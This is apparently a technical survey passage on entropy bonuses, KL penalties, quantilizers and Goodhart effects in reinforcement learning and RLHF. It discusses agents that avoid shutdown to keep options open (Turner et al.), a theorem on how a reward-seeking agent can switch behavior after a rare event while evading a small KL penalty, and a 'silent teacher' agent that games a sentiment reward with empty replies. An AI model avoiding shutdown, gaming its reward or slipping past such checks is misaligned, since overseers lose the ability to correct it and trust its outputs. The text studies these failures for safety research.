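The soft value has an exact interpretation as the value of having options. Suppose that at every step a random amount is added to the value of each action, and the agent sees these amounts before it chooses. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, with mean zero and scale λ, the expected value of the best action is

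λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

An agent with an entropy bonus assigns each state a soft value, which is the value an ordinary maximizer would assign if it expected its preferences among actions to vary at random. Each available action adds another random draw, and the best of many draws tends to be higher than the best of a few.

Other researchers have made future options the goal itself. In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed "causal entropic forces". *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that these forces push a system toward states with more available future paths. In one of Wissner-Gross and Freer's examples, a cart keeps a pole balanced without being instructed to.

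Kappen's *Comment* (2013) objected that the theory can't explain its simplest examples. If random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, the entropy of the future paths is the same from every starting state, so there is no force. Walls that the system bounces off don't change this, though walls that end the path could. Similarly, the agent in the shutdown example prefers to continue only because it gains no more entropy once the episode ends. Kappen also considered replacing entropy with relative entropy, which leads to the cost used in KL control, but this requires reference dynamics that the theory doesn't specify.

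Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. It is the highest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the resulting state. Duplicate actions don't raise it, and at the bottom of the cliff it would be zero because every action has the same result, so it matches the everyday meaning of "options" better than policy entropy does. However, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that maximizing it leads to less varied behavior. Their empowerment agent moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, while the entropy agent visited all four rooms.

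Having many options can also be a means to another goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an Othello program that learned to maximize its own available moves and minimize its opponent's, and argues that agents pursuing other goals would do the same. An entropy bonus directly rewards an agent only for its own options, so the agent has a reason to restrict others only if they would reduce its options or its reward.

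In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues study agents that have no entropy bonus. They define power as, roughly, the average value an agent could achieve from a state across many possible reward functions. They prove that, under certain conditions, keeping options open tends to increase power and tends to be optimal for most reward functions. Shutdown closes off options, so most of these optimal agents avoid it. The result resembles the Gumbel interpretation, except that each agent keeps one reward function throughout, whereas the random amounts in the Gumbel interpretation change at every step.

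An agent with an entropy bonus thus has two reasons to avoid shutdown. It may earn reward more easily if it keeps running, as in Turner and colleagues' theorem, and the bonus makes running valuable even if there is no reward to earn. Replacing the bonus with a KL penalty removes only the second reason.

Neither result shows that such an agent would gather resources or harm people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes Turner and colleagues for moving from shutdown avoidance to resource accumulation at others' expense without an extended argument. The shutdown example shows only that the agent prefers to continue operating. What it would do to keep someone from stopping it depends on which actions are available, how the designer counts them, and what penalties they carry.

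## An entropy bonus compared with anchoring to a trusted base policy

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for spreading its choices over all available actions, whether ordinary or bizarre. A KL penalty to a fixed base policy also discourages the agent from always taking one action, but the base policy contains information about which actions are normal. In the three-action example at λ = 1, the rare action gets 84% of the probability with an entropy bonus and 15% with a KL penalty to the skewed base policy.

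As in Levine's derivation, a KL penalty with weight λ is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of λ log p(a), where p(a) is the base policy's probability of taking action a. At λ = 1, this extra reward is −0.1 for an action that the base policy takes 90% of the time and −13.8 for one that it takes once in a million.

The extra reward can stand in for a goal that nobody wrote down. Suppose the base policy is the maximum entropy solution for some earlier reward, at the same temperature. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that KL-penalized training on a new reward then gives the maximum entropy policy for the sum of the two rewards. So an engineer can add a requirement to a trained robot without knowing its original reward.

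### Using both terms at once

Designers sometimes combine a KL penalty of weight λ with an entropy bonus of weight τ. Collecting the terms in log π gives

E_π[r] + λ Σ_a π(a) log p(a) − (λ+τ) Σ_a π(a) log π(a)

Now define a flattened base policy p̃(a) = p(a)^α / C, where α = λ/(λ+τ) and C is the sum of p(a)^α over all actions. The objective becomes

E_π[r] − (λ+τ) KL(π‖p̃) + (λ+τ) log C

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the two terms together act as a single KL penalty to the flattened base policy, with the coefficients added. The solution is

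π(a) ∝ p(a)^α exp(r(a)/(λ+τ))

*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) derives the corresponding formula for sequences of decisions. The table applies the one-step version to the three-action example, keeping λ + τ at 1.

| λ (KL penalty) | τ (entropy bonus) | Flattened base policy | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0.900, 0.090, 0.010) | (0.669, 0.182, 0.149) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.703, 0.222, 0.074) | (0.251, 0.216, 0.532) |
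| 0 | 1 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.042, 0.114, 0.844) |

With equal weights, an action that is a million times less likely than another under the base policy is only a thousand times less likely under the flattened policy.

Adding an entropy bonus while keeping λ fixed raises the old solution to the power α and rescales it. The actions keep their order, but the ratios between their probabilities move closer to 1. At λ = 1 and τ = 1, for example, the third action's probability rises from 15% to 24%. An entropy bonus added for exploration therefore restores some of the probability that the KL penalty had taken from strange actions.

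In a sequence of decisions, C can differ between states. The term (λ+τ) log C is zero where the base policy always takes the same action and reaches τ log k where it is uniform over k actions. So the agent has some reason to seek states with many options, as it does with an entropy bonus alone, but only to the extent that the base policy would use those options.

Teh and colleagues combined an entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a base policy to train agents on several tasks at once. The agents shared the base policy, which learned the average of their behavior. This improved learning in 3D environments, but a base policy that learns from the agent can stop anchoring it. With a single task and no entropy bonus, the penalty works like a penalty for departing from the agent's previous policy, and the agent converges to maximizing reward alone.

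Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on log p and on entropy separately when adding a second reward to trained robots. On the four-legged Ant, separate weights earned a total reward of 5,568, compared with 4,019 for an ordinary KL penalty. On Hopper, separate weights scored 4,401 and the KL penalty scored 3,864, both worse than the 5,134 the original policy scored without further training. Separate weights add flexibility, but they can't compensate for a base policy that represents the old goal badly.

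### Writing summaries with and without an anchor

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty in language-model training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. It usually penalizes KL divergence from the model as it was before this training.

The idea of dropping the reference policy came from SimPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and performs well without a reference policy. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO follows from the maximum entropy objective. The solution π ∝ exp(r/λ) means that the reward equals λ log π plus a constant, so a preference between two answers can be expressed in terms of their probabilities under the policy. SimPO also divides by the length of each answer and requires a minimum margin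 between the preferred and rejected answers. If an entropy bonus is enough for SimPO, perhaps it is also enough when the model generates new answers during training.

They tested this on Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, using the TL;DR summarization dataset. For a summary y of |y| tokens, the two training rewards were:

- **KL penalty:** r(y) − β[log π(y) − log p(y)]
- **Entropy bonus:** r(y) − (β/|y|) log π(y)

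Suppose the current model gives two 50-token summaries a log-probability of −50 each. The original model gives −50 to the first, which is readable, and −150 to the second, which is garbled. The entropy bonus adds 50β to the reward of both summaries. The KL penalty subtracts 100β from the reward of the garbled summary and doesn't change the reward of the readable one.

GPT-4o-mini judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset. A run is over-optimized when training raises the reward model's score but lowers actual quality.

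| Model | Training | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Before RLHF | – | Won 30–35% of comparisons |
| 1B | KL penalty, well tuned | 10⁻⁶ | Won about 50–55% |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimized at every coefficient |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Reasonably strong |
| 1B | Entropy coefficient of zero | 10⁻⁷ | Won about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Over-optimized, never beat the model before RLHF |

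At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the run with an entropy coefficient of zero did about as well as the runs with a bonus, so the low learning rate probably explains their good results. For the larger model, even one twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty was too high.

Entropy fell and then stayed stable in the successful runs, but rose in the over-optimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the bonus makes over-optimization worse. This is plausible, since a model that drifts into improbable text receives a larger bonus. But entropy may also rise simply because the model is degrading, and the correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. The runs show more clearly that the bonus failed to prevent over-optimization.

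Other remedies also failed on the larger, 2.8B model. Tightening PPO's clipping limit from 0.2 to as low as 0.0001 did not stop over-optimization, which fits the earlier point that small steps can add up to a large change. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty worked on the 1B model, but on the larger model it either stalled learning or allowed over-optimization.

One run with a KL penalty also over-optimized, and it differed from a successful run only in its coefficient. Çağatan and Akgün report that small changes in the coefficient could have large effects, and that each model needed its own value. Divergence from the starting model was also a poor predictor of collapse. The 1B and 2.8B entropy runs ended almost equally far from their starting models, yet only the 2.8B model collapsed.

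The experiments used small models, a single task, and another language model as the judge. The entropy bonus was also divided by the summary's length and the KL penalty was not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing one term over the other. Çağatan and Akgün tried a range of entropy coefficients, so a badly chosen one is less likely to explain the failures. The results are good evidence against relying on an entropy bonus in this setting, but they don't show how the two terms would compare in a much larger model.

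*PrAg-PO* (2026) tested a strong anchor by raising the KL coefficient to 0.04 when training models on mathematics with GRPO. This delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts instead. The study did not repeat Çağatan and Akgün's comparison.

### When the base policy is too sure of itself

A base policy can also be a bad anchor because it is overconfident. Engineers often train base policies to copy expert demonstrations, and the resulting policies may have very little variance in situations the experts never faced. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested the effect of low variance using a base policy whose average actions earned 60% of the best performance. It kept those average actions fixed and reduced the variance around them. As the variance approached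 zero, the KL terms and the gradients exploded, and returns fell.

If the agent and the base policy are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, and their average actions differ by d, the KL divergence between them is d²/(2σ²). For d = 1, it is 0.5 nats at σ = 1 and 50 nats at σ = 0.1. When σ is small, the agent therefore incurs a large penalty for correcting even a small mistake in the base policy.

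A base policy should therefore be uncertain about situations it has not seen, but this uncertainty gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take.

### A loophole in imitation

Designers can rarely anchor an agent directly to people, so they anchor it to a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution can make a KL penalty unreliable, even if the model predicts as well as possible.

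Training the imitator makes the trusted people's divergence from the imitator small, and the KL penalty keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small. Neither limits the agent's divergence from the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the people is infinite.

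A probability of 1 in 1,000 may sound harmless, but an agent looking for reward can make the action much more common. Cohen and colleagues study how cheaply it can do this when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian one. Such an imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the people's behavior, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. The argument then runs as follows:

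1. Take any program that predicts the people's behavior well.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event E occurs, then switches to seeking maximum reward. Suppose this adds Δ bits.
3. The second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. If E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, so no amount of existing data can favor one over the other.
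5. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least about 2^(−Δ) of its probability to reward-seeking behavior. An agent can adopt that behavior for a total divergence of at most Δ log 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

According to the theorem, after any simple, unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence. The bound on the divergence depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and a target level of success, but not on how safely the people behaved or how long the agent runs afterwards.

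If the switch takes 100 bits, the agent incurs at most 69 nats of divergence, once, but can keep collecting the extra reward. Over a million further actions, the divergence averages less than 0.0001 nats per action, so a developer who watches only the average would notice almost nothing.

More training data helps very little. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as experience accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

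Replacing KL divergence with a simpler measure of distance can work worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of how unlikely the actions that gain it were under the base policy. With a limit of 1%, an agent could move 1% of its probability to an action that even a perfect base policy would never take. A limit on KL divergence would at least prevent that. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward.

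The theorem shows that a high-reward policy with a low penalty exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Calling that policy dangerous requires further assumptions, mainly that the reward is flawed and that the agent is capable enough to exploit the flaw. Also, no real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, though developers train language models to predict human text as accurately as possible.

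### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent wrote the teacher's lines and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received these scores as reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

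Fixed KL penalties were hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because once both speakers had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior with moderate success.

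With GPT-3.5-turbo as judge, the original model's teaching won 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent. The 10-nat agent won 82% of its comparisons with the 20-nat agent.

A KL budget also limits how rare the agent's behavior can be under the base policy. If an agent always behaves in a certain way and stays within a budget of 10 nats, the base policy must give that behavior a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral gives this odd but simple behavior a higher probability than it has among people, as the theory predicts.

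With the same total budget, the share of empty replies in longer conversations was about the same for the 10-nat agent and larger for the 20-nat agent, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers who fine-tune language models should therefore track total divergence as well as the average per token.

The experiment was small, with one base model, a crude reward, three runs at 20 nats and four at 10 nats. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little. Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the test does not support the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is usually simple. It does show that an agent can diverge modestly from the base policy early on, as measured by KL, and then keep up behavior that the base policy would almost never start.

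### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the agent to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it. Suppose two models of a driver remain plausible, with equal weight:

| | Wait | Brake | Swerve | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |
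| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

The ordinary imitator averages the models and gives swerving a 5% probability. The pessimistic imitator gives swerving zero probability because one plausible model does. Its action probabilities add up to 80%, and the other 20% of the time it asks a person what to do.

If the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Any agent within a KL budget of this imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people. The designer can make it very likely that the true model remains among the plausible ones by including enough models. The probability of asking for help also tends to zero, since the sum of its cube over time is finite.

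Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or even approximate it reliably. An obvious candidate is an ensemble, a set of models trained to differ from one another, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Taking the minimum across the ensemble doesn't remove a mistake that every member shares.

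Training an ensemble of language models no longer takes much extra compute, but the harder problem of coverage remains. In *POETS*, Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) trained 16 policies that share most of their network, with 7.7% more running time and 16.8% more memory than a single policy. They built the ensemble to explore promising options, not to avoid doubtful ones. Its members differ only in small additions to the final layer, so they may well share the blind spots that a pessimistic imitator would need to expose.

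### Mode collapse under a KL penalty

An anchored agent can also become too narrow. In mode collapse, a model produces only one of several kinds of good answer. Korbak and colleagues credited the KL penalty with preventing this, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof based on the fact that every action the base policy allows keeps a nonzero probability. But that probability can be so small that the agent almost never takes the action.

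GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two answers a and b under the optimal policy:

log( π(a)/π(b) ) = log( p(a)/p(b) ) + (r(a) − r(b))/λ

When the KL penalty has weight λ = 0.001, a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the better answer's relative probability by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. An entropy bonus with the same weight has the same problem, because it also multiplies relative probability by the exponential of the reward advantage divided by λ.

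The formula also gives the temperature at which two actions become equally likely, which is the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in the logs of their base probabilities. For the first and third actions in the running example, this is 3/log 90, or about 0.67, within the range where the agent's behavior changed sharply.

If two answers have equal rewards, anchoring preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the base policy, whereas an entropy bonus makes them equally likely. This is an advantage of the bonus when designers want variety and trust the reward.

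GX-Chen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave both numbers the same reward if correctly formatted. Across a range of KL coefficients, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The exact solution would have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the objective alone doesn't explain this. The other cause is probably training from limited samples, which also causes the entropy collapse discussed earlier. In a small simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO with any positive KL coefficient kept both groups.

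*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason, which applies when a network can't represent the ideal policy. Suppose the network can represent only two policies. One is 95% accurate, gives varied answers and is 2 nats from the base policy. The other is 99% accurate, repeats one kind of answer and is 8 nats away. The varied policy scores higher on the objective when λ is above 0.04/6, or about 0.007. Below that, the repetitive policy scores higher because its small gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for being further from the base policy.

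Researchers disagree about whether a different divergence would help. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) blames the usual KL penalty for the loss of diversity and recommends alternatives. One candidate is the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π), which averages over the base policy instead of the agent's policy. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this can collapse too. If the best strategy's reward exceeds all others by at least Δ, the others together get at most

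λ(1 − p_best)/Δ

where p_best is the best strategy's base probability. At λ = 0.001 and Δ = 0.1, this is less than 1%. The collapse is severe, but much milder than a factor of 10⁴³. For safety, however, the forward version has a serious drawback. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that it can give probability to high-reward actions that the base policy rules out completely.

Two other proposals change the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, which removes the pressure to collapse and leaves the KL penalty to set the distance from the base policy. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, picks a common good answer z and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

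r(z) + λ( log p(z) − log p(y) )

The last part cancels the base policy's preferences, so all the good answers become equally likely. In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs chose between the numbers almost evenly. In a test of creative writing and conversation with Qwen3-1.7B, MARA produced 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 for GRPO. It also scored higher on a reward model not used in training, but one measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

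MARA removes the anchor's protection for every answer above the threshold. If the reward model overrates a bizarre answer that the original model would give one time in a million, MARA makes it as likely as the most common good answer. The method is therefore better suited to tasks with a reliable check, such as a program that verifies the format, than to tasks with a learned judge.

### Good actions the base policy almost never takes

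Cohen and colleagues accept that an anchor strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior may also hold back superhuman performance. An action with a base probability of 1 in a million needs a reward advantage of 13.8λ to become as likely as an action that the base policy nearly always takes. A designer can lower λ, but the agent still has to discover the action. If it starts by sampling from the base policy, 10,000 samples give it a 1% chance of trying the action at least once, and an even chance takes about 700,000.

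An entropy bonus solves this when there are only a few actions, but it helps much less over a language model's large vocabulary, as Shen found.

Once the agent finds such actions, the anchor can't separate good ones from bad ones. Suppose two actions each have a base probability of 1 in a million and a reward 10 higher than normal behavior. One is a real discovery, and the other exploits an error in the reward. The agent takes each about 2% of the time at λ = 1 and about half the time at λ = 0.5. The two actions are equally likely at every λ, so the designer needs another way to tell them apart, such as a better reward or a person who checks unusual actions before the agent carries them out.

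## What KL control offers to mild optimization, and where the aims differ

An anchor doesn't separate good unusual actions from bad ones, so some safety researchers limit how much more likely any action can become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* explains that a quantilizer picks a random action from the top few percent of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. Taylor also observed that quantilizers and KL-penalized agents are two extremes of one family.

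### From exponential tilting to quantilizers

The family uses Rényi divergence, here scaled differently from the version in Dvijotham and Todorov's work on risk:

D_α(π‖p) = 1/(α−1) × log Σ_a π(a) (π(a)/p(a))^(α−1)

The Rényi divergence D_α gives more weight to large density ratios as its order α increases. It becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. Taylor considered an agent that maximizes expected reward minus λD_α. The solution is the exponential tilt at α = 1 and a quantilizer at α = ∞.

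If a policy can give each action at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution, the agent maximizes expected reward by raising the best action to that limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. This is the same as sampling from the best fraction q of the base distribution.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the policies in between. With a binding limit on D_α, the best policy is

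π(a) ∝ p(a) × max(r(a) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1))

where the threshold t makes the policy meet the limit exactly. At order 2, an action's multiplier is proportional to how far its reward exceeds t. At very high orders the exponent is close to zero, so all actions clearly above the threshold get nearly the same multiplier, as in a quantilizer.

The table applies this to the three-action example, with base probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. The last column is calculated as if action 3 were really worth −3.

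| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, λ = 1 | (0.669, 0.182, 0.149) | 0.63 | 14.9 | 0.33 | −0.27 |
| Tilt, λ = 0.72 | (0.474, 0.189, 0.337) | 1.20 | 33.7 | 1.02 | −0.82 |
| Order 2 | (0.196, 0.607, 0.198) | 1.20 | 19.8 | 1.45 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 1.20 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.60 |

The quantilizer earns almost twice as much reward as the tilt at λ = 1, and its maximum density ratio is lower. But its KL divergence is much larger, because it never takes the common action. Among all policies with an expected reward of 1.2, the tilt has the lowest KL divergence and the quantilizer has the lowest maximum density ratio.

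The better choice depends on which actions have the wrong reward, because quantilizing protects best against errors on very rare actions. If action 2 were the one really worth −3, the quantilizer would average −2.4 and the tilt at λ = 0.72 would average 0.44.

A penalty is an awkward way to choose q. At order infinity, the agent in this example always takes action 3 if λ is below about 0.63 and otherwise copies the base policy. No value of λ therefore gives q = 0.1, but limiting the divergence to log 10 does.

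### Comparing the guarantees

Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), never negative, that the reward leaves out. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

E_π[c] ≤ E_p[c]/q

With q = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times the base policy's. MIRI reports that Taylor proved quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost limit.

Exponential tilting has a similar guarantee if the rewards have a known range R, the difference between the highest and the lowest. The density ratio then cannot exceed exp(R/λ). In the example R is 3, so the limit is about 20 at λ = 1 but about 10¹³ at λ = 0.1. This limit also depends on the scale of the reward. If a bug raised action 3's reward from 3 to 30, the tilted policy at λ = 1 would choose that action almost every time. The quantilizer would not change, because it uses only the ranking of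 the actions.

A KL budget by itself offers much less protection. If an event has base probability ε and the agent raises it to x without changing anything else, the divergence is

x log(x/ε) + (1−x) log((1−x)/(1−ε))

A KL budget of 2 nats lets a policy raise an event's probability from one in a million to about 18%. A quantilizer that uses the same 2 nats has 1/q = e², so it can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million. Greater rarity adds little protection under the KL budget, since even an event with a base probability of one in a trillion can reach about 8%.

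Developers can get a quantilizer's limit on density ratios by drawing n outputs from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. The chosen output is one of the n samples, so no output becomes more than n times as likely. In the three-action example, the best of ten draws earns 0.84 on average, while the 0.1-quantilizer earns 1.20 under the same limit.

KL control handles sequences of decisions better than quantilization does. KL divergence adds up over steps, so an agent can solve the problem one step at a time with a soft Bellman equation. Quantilization bounds density ratios, which multiply over steps, so an agent that quantilizes ten successive steps at q = 0.1 could make a complete plan 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To keep the original guarantee, the agent has to quantilize complete plans, and there are usually far too many to rank.

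The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on the hidden part of the reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that human demonstrations supply the base policy and that the hidden part averages at least −k over them. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true average reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Suppose people choose equally often between an action with a hidden benefit of 100 and one with a hidden cost of 100. These effects average to zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may choose only the harmful action.

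Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the agent controlled a hopping robot and earned reward for leaning forward instead of for moving. Agents that maximized the flawed reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games, including a pinball game that was the only test in which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

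### Heavy-tailed rewards

The exp(R/λ) limit is useless if rewards have no practical upper bound. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

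The construction uses a high threshold t and raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the expected reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/P(r > t)), where P is the base probability. For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

Suppose the base policy gives a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1, and let c = 10:

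| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in expected reward | KL (nats) | Order-2 divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

If the outputs' true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly improve it, so the agent scores 15 points higher but does almost no more good than the base policy. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization achieves nothing. It would do actual harm only if the high-scoring outputs were harmful. The exponential tilt doesn't exist for this heavy-tailed reward, since E_p[exp(r/λ)] is infinite at every temperature.

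Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The result can fail without independence. In their counterexample, the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to mediocre outputs whose errors happen to be large and positive.

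Two other papers study how Goodhart effects depend on the error in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

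Quantilizers can have this problem too. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that samples from the base policy until the proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. A very selective quantilizer therefore gains almost nothing over the base policy, although its limit on hidden costs still holds for any given q.

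Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences from a chat model, then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The best input they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible input, so they don't rule out rewards heavy-tailed enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart in some situations, and they warn that errors in future reward models may be heavy-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models works.

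### Limiting a higher-order divergence

The last column of the heavy-tail table suggests limiting the order-2 Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence. As the threshold rises, the KL divergence shrinks but the order-2 divergence grows, because it is much more sensitive to huge density ratios. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in expected proxy reward, for rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but excludes power laws such as 1/t³. An order-2 limit still works for the example in the table, because its average squared reward is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an order-2 limit of 2 nats keeps the expected reward below about 4.7, while a KL limit of 2 nats allows arbitrarily high expected reward.

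Zhang and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small proxy reward model and scored its outputs with a stronger one. They made the proxy scores heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. They found the same pattern when a model learned to produce token sequences that exploited flaws in another reward model.

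The comparison favors the Rényi penalties because they all had the same coefficient as the KL penalty. For a given policy, Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so a higher order also means a stronger penalty. A larger KL coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse. The theorem limits only the proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee good outputs. The artificial tails would not have affected an exact quantilizer, since raising scores to a power doesn't change their ranking.

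### Softness as a shortage, a tool or a goal

These fields use similar formulas for different purposes. In Ortega and Braun's theory of bounded rationality, an agent is soft because its resources for deliberation are limited. If λ represents the scarcity of computation, the agent becomes less soft as computation becomes more plentiful. In the three-action example, lowering λ from 1 to 0.25 raises the probability of action 3 from 15% to over 99%. If the reward for that action is wrong, better hardware makes the agent more dangerous even though its goal stays the same.

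Maximum entropy methods use randomness mainly for exploration and robustness, and designers who trust the reward often reduce the randomness late in training. Mild optimization requires keeping it once the agent is well trained, even if the agent no longer needs it to perform well, because that is when the agent is most able to find errors in the reward.

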